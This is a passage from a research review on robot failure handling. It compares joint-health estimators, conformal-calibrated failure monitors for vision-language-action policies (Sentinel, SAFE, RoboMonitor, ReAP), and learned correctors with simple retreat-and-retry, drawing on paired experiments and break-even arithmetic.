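Readability accounts for only part of that drop in success rate, because this version also lacks RAFT's form of memory. The same design with an untrained estimator, whose outputs are meaningless, succeeded in 64.4 per cent of episodes. Training the estimator to give readable answers therefore lowered the success rate by about 5 points, and the change of design accounts for the other 6.

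In other studies, a readable estimate improved performance. It raised survival by 28 points on Zhong and colleagues' robot. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) trained a network to estimate each joint's remaining strength, from 0 to 1, and gave the estimates to the policy. In simulation, this policy earned an average reward of 52.1 controlling the two-legged robot Cassie on flat ground with faulty joints, while a policy trained on the same faults without an estimate earned 16.9. Replacing the separate values with a single score for the whole robot lost much of the benefit, so knowing which joints are weak helps.

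These results are compatible with RAFT's because the studies compared fault estimates with different alternatives. Zhong's and Zhang's groups compared using an estimate with having no fault information, while Castan and Olivarez-Mendez compared it with a policy that had already learned from an informed critic. The type of robot may matter too, since a floating platform can push back against any drift, but a walking robot has to take its weight off a particular leg.

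The trade-off also depends partly on design. Engineers could run the estimator beside RAFT and send its output only to a mechanic, which resembles Nelson and Narens's "spylike" arrangement, and the policy would perform exactly as before. But the mechanic's display might then have little to do with what the policy was responding to. It could also be wrong, since Castan and Olivarez-Mendez suspect that a stuck-open thruster can't be identified from the platform's motion alone.

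CAPABLE falls between the two. Nobody can read its 64-number code directly, but the networks trained with it predict how far each joint will turn. If they kept predicting almost no movement for joint 2, an engineer would have a good reason to inspect it, though Khoshnazar and colleagues didn't test the predictions as a diagnosis. Including the predictions in training also improved the correction, raising success with joint 2 locked from 43.7 to 59.3 per cent.

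### Borrowing from a remembered success

Correction can also work without a model of faults. RTCF, the method in *Retrieve in Time, Correct in Frequency* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), stores recordings of episodes in which a frozen VLA succeeded and uses them to adjust its later plans, without further training.

While the robot works, the program compares the sequence of images so far with every stored recording of a success and finds the best-matching moment in any of them. It uses the whole sequence because a single image would often be ambiguous. For example, a gripper above a bowl can look the same before and after it has put something in. The program then takes the actions that followed the matching moment in the recording.

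It doesn't replay them, because the objects may now be in slightly different places. It separates both the recorded actions and the VLA's plan into slow components, which describe the overall sweep of the arm, and fast ones, which describe small, quick adjustments. It changes only the slow components:

new value = VLA's value + 0.1 × clip(recorded value − VLA's value, −limit, limit)

If the VLA's value is 0.50, the recorded value is 0.90 and the limit is 0.30, the difference of 0.40 is capped at 0.30 and the new value is 0.53. The fast components and the gripper's opening and closing stay as the VLA planned them.

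In simulation, RTCF raised the success rate from 86.4 to 88.4 per cent over 2,000 episodes. Almost all of the gain came from 500 episodes of long tasks, where it rose from 61.6 to 68.6 per cent. When Fan and colleagues also applied the correction to the fast components, success on the long tasks fell to 50.0 per cent, below that of the VLA alone. The correction adds only about 12 milliseconds to each plan.

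The simulated arm was healthy in all of these episodes. If a joint locks, a recording from a healthy arm might call for a movement the damaged arm can no longer make. The recording could still help, since J-PARC also steers a damaged arm towards a healthy one's path, but nobody has tested this. RTCF also has no monitor to detect whether the VLA's plan needs correcting, so it adjusts plans that would have worked. Performance improved on six of the ten long tasks and got worse on three.

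## Alarms that predict when a manipulation policy will fail

A method like RTCF would need a monitor to identify which plans to correct. Such a monitor is hard to build for a manipulation policy, which handles objects, because many failures involve no fault that an engineer could list in advance. For example, the gripper may close beside the cup, or the arm may waver between two objects, while every sensor and motor works normally.

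A monitor can look for signs of failure by checking whether the policy keeps changing its plan, or by examining the policy's internal features, the numbers its network computes on the way to an action. It can also have a vision-language model judge the camera images, or predict what the proposed action will lead to. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) calls a monitor reactive if it has to wait until the mistake is visible, and proactive if it can raise an alarm before the robot executes the action.

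### Setting a threshold from successes alone

Conformal calibration sets a monitor's alarm threshold using only successful episodes, which is convenient because failures are varied and can be costly to collect.

Suppose an engineer records 19 successful episodes and notes the monitor's highest score in each. The largest of these 19 numbers is 7.4, so the engineer sets the alarm to go off above 7.4. The robot then completes another successful episode. If all 20 episodes come from the same conditions, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The new one therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring above 7.4, and the false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent. In general, with n successful episodes and a threshold at the k-th lowest score,

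false-alarm rate ≤ 1 − k / (n + 1)

This rate is per episode, not per moment. It is also an average over all the sets of 19 episodes the engineer might have recorded, so an unlucky set can give a worse threshold.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a useless monitor that produced random numbers would also satisfy it. Agia notes that a guarantee of catching failures would also require failed episodes for calibration. The false-alarm guarantee depends on new episodes coming from the same conditions as the calibration episodes, which may not be true in an unfamiliar kitchen.

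Normal scores often vary during an episode, for instance rising while the gripper makes contact. Several newer monitors therefore use a threshold that changes over time:

threshold(t) = average score(t) + q × normal spread(t)

The engineer chooses q so that, say, 95 per cent of successful episodes stay below the threshold from start to finish. A separate 5 per cent limit for each moment would be much too loose, because with 20 independent checks, 64 per cent of successful episodes would trigger at least one alarm.

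### Sentinel: erratic plans and stalled tasks

Agia and colleagues introduced Sentinel in 2024, and a chapter of Agia's dissertation describes it. Sentinel monitors diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, so the same observation can lead to different plans. It has two detectors and stops the robot if either raises an alarm.

The first, STAC, detects erratic behaviour. Suppose a policy plans 16 actions, executes eight and then plans again. The last eight actions of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same period, so they should roughly agree. A single pair of plans could differ by chance, because it may be sensible to pass an obstacle on either side, so STAC samples many plans each time and measures the distance between the two sets. The distance is small if half the plans went left both times, and large if nearly all went left before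 and nearly all go right now. STAC adds up these distances over the episode, so it also picks up slight but persistent jitter.

STAC misses failures in which the policy is consistently wrong, such as when it repeatedly plans to put an object in the wrong place or stands still. The second detector is meant to catch these failures. It prompts a vision-language model, usually GPT-4o, to judge whether the robot is failing, based on the images so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. This detector is slow, since GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, and it misses some erratic movements because they are hard to see on video.

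The table compares the detectors on two simulated mobile arms closing a box, where most failures were erratic, and on a real robot pushing a chair.

| Detector | Box: failures caught | Box: successes with no false alarm | Chair: failures caught | Chair: successes with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 99% | 94% | 80% | 90% |
| Vision-language model | 77% | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| Sentinel (both) | 100% | 87% | 100% | 90% |

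In the box test, the second detector mostly added false alarms, and overall accuracy fell from 96 per cent with STAC alone to 91 per cent with both. The second detector was more useful in other simulated tests, where the changes mainly caused a lack of progress. STAC alone caught 44 per cent of those failures and the two detectors together caught 93 per cent, though the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

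The chair results cover only 20 episodes, and the team calibrated STAC for that task on ten successful episodes. With ten calibration episodes, the method cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

The box task also supports Agia's objection to treating unfamiliar observations as failures. When the box had a new size, the policy still succeeded in 41 per cent of episodes. Three monitors measured how unfamiliar the observations were, and they raised a false alarm in every one of those successes. GPT-4o also judged every episode a failure when it received a single image instead of a video.

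Agia describes Sentinel as detecting failures while they happen rather than predicting them. Agia's team also calibrated STAC separately for each task, which is impractical for a VLA that accepts any written instruction.

### SAFE: one monitor for many tasks

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trained a single monitor to cover many tasks. It needs only one plan and adds less than a millisecond. STAC is slower on a large VLA because it draws ten plans, which made π0-FAST, a variant of π0, take 2.2 times as long as drawing one.

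SAFE takes as input the features from the VLA's last layer, just before the network turns them into an action. When π0-FAST failed in simulation, these features moved into the same region whatever the task was. One version of SAFE uses a small network to convert the features at each step into a number between 0 and 1, and keeps a running total over the episode.

Each training episode needs only a label of success or failure. In simulation, Gu and colleagues used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks, with 50 episodes of each, and SimplerEnv, which imitates real robot set-ups. On a real arm, they recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. They held some tasks out of training each time, including three of the 13 on the real arm.

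The measure of SAFE's performance is the chance that it gives a failed episode a higher score than a successful one, so guessing would get 50 per cent. The table gives the results for the version described above.

| Policy and tests | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 90.1% | 80.4% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 89.5% | 84.8% |
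| π0-FAST, real arm | 86.8% | 64.2% |

On new tasks, SAFE kept most of its accuracy in simulation but lost much of it on the real arm. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were so varied that their failures had little in common. SAFE still scored highest of the methods they tested on the arm, but the runner-up got 60.3 per cent, and both scores varied by about 5 points depending on which tasks were held out.

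The false-alarm guarantee didn't hold reliably on new tasks either. Gu and colleagues calibrated the threshold on familiar tasks. On three of the five benchmarks, successful episodes of new tasks triggered false alarms at a higher rate than the researchers had set.

With π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, SAFE flagged 40 per cent of failures after the first step, long before a person watching the recording would have intervened. The robot had probably made no visible mistake by then, so SAFE may have learned to recognise tasks or starting positions that the policy handles badly. Such a warning could be useful before the robot starts, but it doesn't indicate when to step in.

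The labels may contribute to this. Ma and colleagues point out that SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed episode as a failure, even while the robot was doing well, and they show examples in which its alarm comes too early or too late. In *FailureSpot*, people instead mark the moment when the robot stops making progress. To reduce this work, the program first trains on warning signs that are easy to detect, such as frozen or wildly changing actions, and people then label only the episodes where its predictions are least certain. Ma and colleagues report that this improved both the detection of failed episodes and the timing of alarms for three VLAs.

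### RoboMonitor: no access to the policy

STAC and SAFE need access to the policy, either to sample plans or to read its features. *RoboMonitor* needs only the instruction and recent camera images, so it can monitor a controller whose network is private. It outputs the current phase of the task, such as "pick" or "place", along with the probability that the robot has failed and the probability that it has finished.

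Its training has two stages. The first uses 25 hours of unlabelled recordings from 12 tasks and two types of robot. The network learns to predict the features of later images from earlier images and the robot's commands, and to infer the commands from the change between images. The second stage uses 52 or 100 episodes from four tasks, in which people labelled the phases, failures and completions.

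The smaller set was enough to recognise phases with 93 per cent accuracy, but not to detect failures. Failure detection was scored by average precision, the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold drops to catch more failures. RoboMonitor scored 46 per cent with 52 labelled episodes and 72 per cent with 100. Robometer, a model that estimates a robot's progress, scored 59 and 68 per cent after training on the same labels. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a Google model released in July 2026, scored 33 per cent when given a few labelled examples but no further training. Labelled failures on the task itself apparently still help much more than general knowledge of robots and images.

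RoboMonitor did better in use than in the offline test, which was deliberately hard, with many mistakes and varied robot speeds. In 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, it caught 11 of 12 failures. As in the reel-packing trials, it triggered no false recoveries, although with only 40 trials the true rate could still be as high as 7 per cent. In both sets of trials, it monitored a program that chose among simpler skills.

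These results don't measure how RoboMonitor would do on a new task, because all four tasks were in the labelled training set. Two of them were missing from the unlabelled recordings, so at least the first stage doesn't have to cover every task. The results also don't include lead time. RoboMonitor processes the images in about 0.2 seconds, but it is reactive, so it can't detect a failure until it is visible.

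### ReAP: scoring an action before the robot takes it

Camera images can look normal just before a bad action. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, therefore add a forecast to a camera-based monitor. Their program works in four steps:

1. A detector condenses the current images into a short list of numbers and converts this summary into a risk between 0 and 1.
2. A predictor takes the summary and the actions the policy has just proposed, and estimates what the summary will be after those actions. It looks ten steps ahead for most policies but only one step ahead for OpenVLA, which plans a single action at a time.
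3. The final stage of the detector converts the predicted summary into a second risk.
4. The program raises an alarm if either risk crosses its own threshold.

The training labels are a compromise between SAFE's and those of Ma and colleagues. Every moment of a successful episode is labeled with a risk of 0. In a failed episode, the labeled risk rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so nobody has to mark when the failure began.

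Liu and colleagues trained the program on 300 episodes of the LIBERO-10 tasks for each of two policies, and on 192 episodes of eight two-armed tasks for each of two other policies. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that triggered no alarm.

| Policy | ReAP's detector alone | Detector and predictor | Best other monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
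| OpenVLA | 74.4% | 77.0% | 80.8% |
| π0 | 83.8% | 86.5% | 87.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 81.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 75.2% | 77.9% | 63.6% |

On this measure, ReAP beat every other monitor on only one of the four policies. It came first on all four by Liu and colleagues' main measure, which gives more credit for earlier alarms. A failure caught halfway through an episode counts half as much as one caught at the start. This is reasonable if early warnings are valuable, but it also rewards an alarm that comes long before anything has gone wrong.

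For the comparison with SAFE, Liu and colleagues trained it on their own rising labels, which made its alarms earlier but cut its balanced accuracy on OpenVLA from 79.7 to 68.7 per cent. With its original labels, SAFE was more accurate than ReAP, but its alarms came so late that they would rarely have been useful.

Adding the predictor changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +2.7 points, but its clearer benefit was earlier alarms. With OpenVLA, the average alarm came 33 per cent of the way through a failed episode instead of 45 per cent, counting missed failures as 100 per cent.

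To measure lead time, Liu and colleagues had another vision-language model estimate when each failure began. ReAP caught about 61 of OpenVLA's 75 failures, and its alarms came on average 8 per cent of an episode before the estimated start. For π0, it caught about 47 of 60, and the average lead was 4.5 per cent. In episodes of 535 steps, these leads are about 43 and 24 steps.

Both lead times are longer than the predictor's forecasts, which covered one step for OpenVLA and ten for π0. The lead must therefore come largely from early signs of trouble that the program learned to associate with failure, rather than from a forecast of the failure itself. In a separate test with π0, the predictor was almost equally accurate whether it forecast one step or ten.

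On a real two-armed robot running π0.5, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71 per cent for folding cloth, 90 per cent for stacking plates and 80 per cent for picking up cubes. Each task had its own monitor and only 40 test episodes.

Using two alarms weakens the false-alarm guarantee. If each goes off in at most 15 per cent of successful episodes, at least one could go off in up to 30 per cent. In one run with OpenVLA and both alarms set to 15 per cent, 21 of 75 successful episodes (28 per cent) triggered an alarm. The same arithmetic applies to Sentinel, whose vision-language model has no guaranteed false-alarm rate.

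ReAP also had difficulty with new tasks. After training on seven LIBERO-10 tasks, it reached 67.7 per cent balanced accuracy on the other three with OpenVLA, barely above the best alternative's 66.1 per cent. Liu and colleagues set the thresholds using episodes of the new tasks, an advantage that SAFE did not have in its own tests.

The monitor transferred better from OpenVLA to π0 than from π0 to OpenVLA. A monitor trained on OpenVLA's episodes reached 81.8 per cent accuracy on π0, compared with 86.5 per cent for one trained on π0 itself. In the other direction, accuracy fell from 77.0 to 67.6 per cent. Both policies controlled the same type of simulated arm, so these results don't show whether the monitor would work on a different robot.

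### When the monitor is as lost as the policy

A monitor can fail under the same unfamiliar conditions as the policy, which is when the robot needs it most. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on a real arm with clutter, new objects, different lighting and new tasks. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With π0, SAFE scored 0.41, while calling every episode a failure would have scored 0.73.

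Rajaprakash and colleagues then added episodes with extra objects, altered scenes and reworded instructions to both the training and the calibration data. The score rose to 0.54, still below the constant alarm's. With π0-FAST it rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the constant alarm's 0.77. Adding such episodes helps if engineers can roughly guess what the robot will encounter, but conformal calibration doesn't protect against changes they didn't anticipate.

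SAFE is especially vulnerable to the policy's perception errors because its input comes from the policy's own network. An odd reflection that distorts the policy's features also distorts the monitor's input. RoboMonitor and ReAP's detector process the images separately, so they may avoid some of these errors. But they rely on the same kind of camera images as the policy, so a smeared lens could mislead both the policy and its monitor.

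Even a correct alarm may not indicate what is wrong. SAFE and ReAP output only a risk, which could be the same for a slipping cup, a locked joint and a misunderstood instruction. Ziegler and colleagues' program could choose a repair for the walking robot because it had first traced the fault to a sensor. RoboMonitor's phase labels help somewhat, since a failure during "pick" suggests trying the grasp again, but engineers still had to define the recovery routines in advance. ReAP has no recovery routine. In its real-robot tests, it recorded each alarm and let the robot continue, so the results measure the quality of the warnings, not how many tasks they could have saved.

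## Does learned correction beat simply backing up and trying again?

A robot that can detect its failures still needs a way to recover from them. One option is to train a second network that briefly takes over, corrects the problem and returns control to the policy. A much simpler option is to move the arm back to where it was a little earlier and let the policy try again. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, compared the two options using a frozen π0.5 policy on four simulated tasks. The learned corrector helped on one task, and on that task they could not detect a difference between it and a scripted retreat.

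### A stall monitor and a corrector without a camera

The tasks come from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. When a policy like π0.5 fails, the arm often slows down, hovers or repeats a movement without finishing, so the monitor looks for a stall. It first waits until step

T = 1.2 × (step by which three quarters of successful practice runs have finished)

or until step 100 if that is later. For the task of hitting a block with a hammer, T is 148. After that, the monitor raises an alarm if the arm's movement collapses. In 400 episodes without correction, it missed none of the 208 failures and raised a false alarm in 18 per cent of the successes. A simpler trigger, the timer, ignores the arm's movement and goes off at step T.

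After an alarm, the corrector replaces π0.5's actions for 40 steps and then returns control. The corrector is a tiny network with 75,828 parameters. Its only input is the robot's 14 joint angles, so it has no information about where the hammer or the block is.

The corrector learned from a planner with privileged access to the simulator's exact state. Whenever the monitor raised an alarm in training, the planner attempted a rescue. The researchers then replayed each case from the moment of the alarm, three times with the rescue and three times in each of two versions without it. They kept a rescue if it worked at least once and neither version without it succeeded more than once. They kept 87 of 175 rescues on the first three tasks and another 29 on the fourth.

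The scripted retreat also lasts 40 steps. It moves every joint steadily back to where it was 120 steps earlier, without planning or learning.

### Running the same scene again

The simulator's seed number fixes the scene at the start of each episode. But π0.5 chooses its actions partly at random, so two runs from the same seed can end differently. In the hammer task, 60 per cent of the seeds gave both successes and failures across three runs without correction.

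This makes rescues hard to count. If π0.5 fails in a scene and then succeeds in the same scene with the corrector switched on, the corrector may have done nothing, because the second run started afresh and may never have stalled. Sheng and colleagues therefore ran the policy again on each seed without the corrector, as a placebo, to measure how many failures a corrector that did nothing would appear to rescue.

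They used 324 seeds per task and three repeats of each, which makes 3,888 pairs of episodes with and without correction.

| Task | Success without correction | Net gain from correction, in points (95% interval) | Failures that succeeded with correction | Failures that succeeded on a plain re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 54.0% | +13.5 (9.4 to 17.7) | 63.5% | 43.2% |
| Rotate a QR code | 60.8% | +0.6 (−2.9 to 4.2) | 40.7% | 43.3% |
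| Place an object to the left | 38.3% | +2.3 (−1.0 to 5.6) | 22.5% | 20.8% |
| Place an object to the right | 34.0% | −0.8 (−4.3 to 2.5) | 21.5% | 21.5% |

The QR code task best shows why the placebo is needed. Without the placebo, a researcher could truthfully report that the corrector rescued two fifths of all failures in that task, even though the corrector had no detectable effect. In the hammer task, about two thirds of the apparent rescues would have happened without the corrector.

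The placebo, a plain re-run, doesn't reduce the net gain of 13.5 points. A re-run turns as many successes into failures as it rescues, and the net gain already subtracts successes that became failures.

Pairing also matters because results can vary between launches of the same code. When Sheng and colleagues launched the same hammer episodes eleven times with identical code, success without correction varied by up to 14.5 points. Comparing a corrected average from one launch with an uncorrected average from another could therefore show a large gain, or hide one, by chance.

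### When correction is worth its mistakes

Let b be the share of episodes that succeed without correction, ρ the share of failures that correction rescues, and β the share of successes that it breaks. Failures make up 1 − b of all episodes, so correction gains ρ(1 − b) and loses βb:

net gain = ρ(1 − b) − βb

In the hammer task, b was 0.54, ρ was 0.635 and β was 0.291:

0.635 × 0.46 − 0.291 × 0.54 = 0.292 − 0.157 = 0.135

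Out of 100 episodes, the corrector turned about 29 failures into successes and about 16 successes into failures. A plain re-run changed about 20 each way. Roughly 9 of the corrector's 13.5 points came from fixing more failures than the re-run did, and the other 4 from spoiling fewer successes.

The net gain is above zero only if

ρ / β > b / (1 − b)

For the hammer task, the left side is 2.18 and the right side is 1.17. The right side climbs quickly as the policy improves. If a policy already succeeds 90 per cent of the time, correction helps only if it rescues failures at more than nine times the rate at which it breaks successes. With the hammer task's ρ and β, correction would lower that policy's success rate by 20 percentage points. A corrector that helps a weak policy can therefore harm a strong one, although a policy that reliable would probably also vary less from run to run, which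 would reduce β.

Sheng and colleagues suggest using the rule before deployment by running 324 pairs and comparing the two sides. This correctly picked out the hammer task. For the QR code task, it gave 1.31 against 1.72, which suggested that correction would do harm, but with all 972 pairs the order reversed, to 1.61 against 1.55. The check is therefore useful only when the two sides are far apart.

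The same rates determine whether it pays to filter out false alarms. Suppose a program suppresses some alarms, and a share p of them come from episodes that would have succeeded anyway. Suppressing those saves pβ, while suppressing the rest loses (1 − p)ρ. The filter helps only if

p > ρ / (ρ + β) = 0.686

The best filter that the team built for the hammer task reached 0.633, so it would have cost more rescues than it saved successes.

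### Retreating, pausing and planning

To find out which part of the corrector mattered, Sheng and colleagues replaced it with simpler and more elaborate responses in the hammer task.

| Trigger and response | Pairs of episodes | Change in success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor, learned corrector | 972 | +13.5 |
| Monitor, scripted retreat | 972 | +14.9 |
| Timer, scripted retreat | 972 | +15.3 |
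| Pause | 324 | less than 2 |
| Same fixed action every time | 324 | less than 2 |
| Planner with privileged information | 324 | about −15 |

The pause let π0.5 plan again from where it had stalled, but this didn't help. Moving the arm in a way unrelated to the scene didn't help either. The benefit apparently comes from returning to an earlier posture, perhaps because π0.5 has learned what to do from there.

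The corrector may have learned to do much the same as backing up and trying again. Of the 87 rescues from the first three tasks, 27 came from routines in which the planner backed the arm away before trying again. The corrector also has no camera, so it can't aim at the hammer and may have been able to learn little more than a general movement towards safer postures.

The planner did poorly even though it had perfect information about the scene and the corrector had learned from it. Even among the rescues that the researchers kept, most had worked in only one or two of three attempts. The planner also kept control until the end of the task instead of returning it after 40 steps, and it caused failures in more than half of the episodes that would otherwise have succeeded. The size of the loss is uncertain because the researchers didn't save the results of individual episodes in this test.

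### Why "no difference detected" is not "the same"

The retreat's gains are slightly larger than the corrector's, but chance could easily produce a gap that size. With only ten episodes of each, almost any two methods would show no detectable difference, so this result doesn't establish that the two are equally good.

To claim equivalence, researchers have to rule out any difference large enough to matter. Sheng and colleagues set that threshold at 5 points in advance, and required the whole 90 per cent interval for the difference to lie between −5 and +5. An interval from −2 to 6 would fail even though it includes zero, because it extends beyond +5.

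The team measured the difference in two ways. When they compared success rates directly, the retreat on a timer was 0.7 points better than the corrector, with an interval from −2.6 to 4.0, which is within the 5-point limit for equivalence. But the two methods had run in separate launches, and success rates drift between launches. When they compared each method's gain over the uncorrected policy in its own launch, the retreat was 1.9 points better, and the interval extended beyond the limit. They then repeated the experiment with both methods in a single launch, and again detected no difference but could not claim equivalence.

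The retreat could therefore be several points better than the corrector, or perhaps slightly worse. The 5-point limit is more than a third of the 13.5-point gain, so even passing the test would have shown only rough equality. The experiment still gives a designer good reason to try the retreat first, because it found no evidence that the extra work of training this corrector led to better results.

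The comparison also gave the corrector some advantage. The researchers used practice episodes to choose its training run and its 40-step duration, then used the same duration for the retreat. But they also used one corrector for all four tasks, which may have held it back. In a separate test, a version trained on only three tasks did 7.6 points better with the hammer, although its lead in the repeat experiment was only 2.7 points and could have been chance.

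### Three tasks where neither method helped

The retreat didn't produce a detectable gain on the other three tasks either. When the robot had to place an object to the left, the retreat under the monitor turned successes into failures at a rate 12.6 points higher than a plain re-run did.

Whether a policy's failures are mostly bad luck doesn't seem to determine whether a retreat helps, because a plain re-run rescued as many failures in the QR code task as in the hammer task. The alarm's settings may also matter. Making it go off earlier raised success by 8.3 points when placing an object to the left, though the researchers couldn't show that this was better than their standard setting.

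A full restart might beat all of these methods. If a robot could recognise a failed episode, put every object back and start again, it would rescue about 43 per cent of its failures in the hammer task without turning any successes into failures. The break-even formula gives a gain of 0.432 × 0.46, or about 20 percentage points. Sheng and colleagues calculated this figure but didn't test it, since their robot couldn't reset the scene.

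### How much of the reported gains a plain retry explains

Backing up and retrying is an established method. In *To Err is Robotic*, Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) trained a network to estimate how much longer a task should take. If progress falls behind that estimate, the robot withdraws its arm and tries again, choosing the plan that stays furthest from the places where it failed before. This raised the success rate by more than 20 points in simulation and 50 on a real robot. *ProbeAct* (2026) similarly adjusts the actions of frozen VLAs near places where they have failed repeatedly.

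In *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026), the robot learns between attempts. After a failure, the arm returns to its starting pose while the objects stay where they are. The program finds the actions after which the estimated chance of success fell most, and spends a few seconds training the policy to prefer alternatives. This changes the policy's weights, so it is retraining on a very short timescale. The program also adds small random movements to the next attempt.

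FAR raised average success in simulation by 17.6 percentage points, with up to five attempts per episode. Hao and colleagues also gave the unchanged policy five attempts. On one group of six tasks, success rose from 47.0 to 59.1 per cent with plain retrying and to 63.4 per cent with FAR. On a second benchmark, it rose from 52.2 to 64.9 per cent with plain retrying and to 70.9 per cent with FAR. Plain retrying therefore accounts for about 70 per cent of FAR's gain. In these tests, steering away from past failures, as Du and colleagues do, was no better than plain retrying.

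The random movements explain part of the remaining improvement. In a further comparison, the unchanged policy succeeded in 68.3 per cent of episodes with plain retries, 72.0 per cent with random movements added, and 74.9 per cent with the full method. The runs weren't paired, so differences of a few points are hard to trust. FAR also depends on the simulator or a time limit to tell when an attempt has failed.

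A simple return does even better in *Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents CoRe, a recovery method for frozen VLAs that needs no training on failures. One test changes the instruction partway through a task, for example from picking up a cube to pushing a different one. CoRe simulates how the policy would carry out the new instruction from an earlier, normal state, then moves the arm and any relevant objects to a point on that path. In 270 episodes, it succeeded 90.7 per cent of the time, compared with 89.6 per cent for returning everything to the earlier state and 88.5 per cent for returning everything to the start. Without recovery, π0.5 succeeded about 36 per cent of the time in the full set of such tests.

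CoRe's advantage over these simpler methods is speed. After its corrections, the policy needed 74 steps to finish, compared with about 108 after the simpler methods. CoRe also moved fewer objects, 0.67 per episode instead of more than one. On a real arm, in trials paired by layout, it raised successes from 21 to 90 out of 100, but that test did not include a simple return.

### Evidence that a learned correction can add something

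The best evidence for learned correction comes from Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Corrector*. Their frozen π0.5 plans 50 actions at a time and normally executes them all before it processes another image. A separate network predicts how the features of the camera image should change after each action, and the program calculates

mismatch = 1 − cosine similarity between the predicted and actual change

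The mismatch is 0 if the two changes point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. When the mismatch stays unusually high for five steps, the program discards the rest of the plan and has π0.5 make a new one. It also uses the network to steer the new plan towards movements that should undo the drift.

Pan and colleagues tested a monitor and corrector on all 50 RoboTwin tasks, with 5,000 episodes per method and the same seeds for each. Success rose from 65.4 to 73.1 per cent. Making a new plan every 30 steps, without a monitor or corrector, reached 69.4 per cent, so about half of the gain doesn't require them.

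A second experiment, with 2,500 paired episodes per method on another benchmark, separates the alarm from the steering.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| New plan on a fixed schedule | 61.3% |
| New plan after an alarm | 62.4% |
| New plan after an alarm, steered in a random direction | 61.9% |
| New plan after an alarm, steered by the network | 67.1% |

The random steering was as strong as the learned steering, so the extra 5 points must come from the network's steering direction. The October 2026 version of VLA-Corrector includes a comparison with an unlearned response to the same alarm, although Sheng and colleagues list VLA-Corrector among the systems that lack one.

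The two results are compatible. Pan and colleagues' network uses camera images and acts soon after the robot starts to drift, while Sheng and colleagues' corrector uses only joint angles and acts after the arm has stalled. Pan and colleagues didn't test backing up, so neither experiment settles whether learned steering would work better.

### Larger gains without a simple comparison

Some of the largest reported gains come from systems that nobody has compared with backing up and trying again. *ReCoVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps π0.5 frozen. A vision-language model examines five images taken 15 seconds apart and tries to name the failure, such as a vegetable in the wrong bowl. If it recognises one, it switches on a residual policy trained in simulation for that kind of failure. The training rewards each stage only once the previous one is complete, so the robot gets no reward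 for moving towards the bowl until it has grasped the vegetable.

ReCoVLA raised average success on three simulated tasks from 36.7 to 66.7 per cent, and reached 61.7 per cent on a real robot. With 20 trials per task, the simulated gain is from 22 to 40 successes out of 60, too large to dismiss as luck. Rewarding every stage at once gave only 48.3 per cent, so the design of the training matters. But the experiment did not test backing up and trying again, which might have recovered some of the same failures with much less effort.

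In RACER, an earlier system, a vision-language model describes each mistake and gives the policy instructions for correcting it. Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) report 70.2 per cent success on 18 simulated tasks, compared with 62.9 per cent for RVT, the policy they built on. They also retrained that policy on about 10,000 new episodes that included recoveries, so the gain cannot be attributed to the language guidance alone. In ReCoVLA's tests, RACER succeeded in only 43 per cent of episodes.

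RACER's successors produce corrections that a robot can execute directly. In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on 131,000 simulated failures, each paired with a movement that fixes it. They report average improvements of up to 22.6 per cent for three VLAs, compared with the same VLAs without help. *FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by making "Retry" and "Reset" learned behaviours.

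These systems may still fix problems that a retreat can't, because a retreat restores only the arm's position. If broccoli is in the wrong bowl, moving the arm back leaves it there, and π0.5 may have no skill for taking it out. *Recova* (2026) addresses this by combining learned and programmed recovery routines with a visual check that the scene has been restored.

### Stalls are easier to retry than broken parts

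Sheng and colleagues tested one policy and one small corrector on one benchmark, and most of their results come from a single task. They did not test on a real robot, where retreating at the wrong moment could cause a collision. Real-robot trials also can't be reset from a seed, so a placebo would require someone to rebuild the same scene by hand.

Their failures were also the kind that backing up and trying again can fix. The robot's joints and sensors all worked, and π0.5 often succeeded on the second attempt. A locked joint will still be locked after the arm backs up, and may prevent it from backing up at all. An encoder that reads 0.3 too high will give the policy a false angle on every attempt. Cully and colleagues' hexapod recovered from a missing leg by trying again, but only because each attempt used a different gait.

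## Whether a controller that monitors another shows self-reflection

Sheng and colleagues' monitor detects that a robot's arm has stalled, which few people would call introspection. The makers of some earlier robots made much stronger claims about fairly similar designs. In 2011, Scientific American described the two-controller robot as capable of metacognition, or "thinking about thinking". Lipson told the magazine that the group's "holy grail" was to give machines the kind of self-awareness humans have. Bongard has called the four-legged robot of 2006 "conscious" on a primitive level, and The Engineer headlined its report *the conscious robot*.

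In the abstract of the 2011 talk, published by the AAAS, Lipson argued that reflective processes are essential for consciousness and perhaps for a form of self-awareness. Even if that is right, a robot could have reflective processes and still lack other things that consciousness requires.

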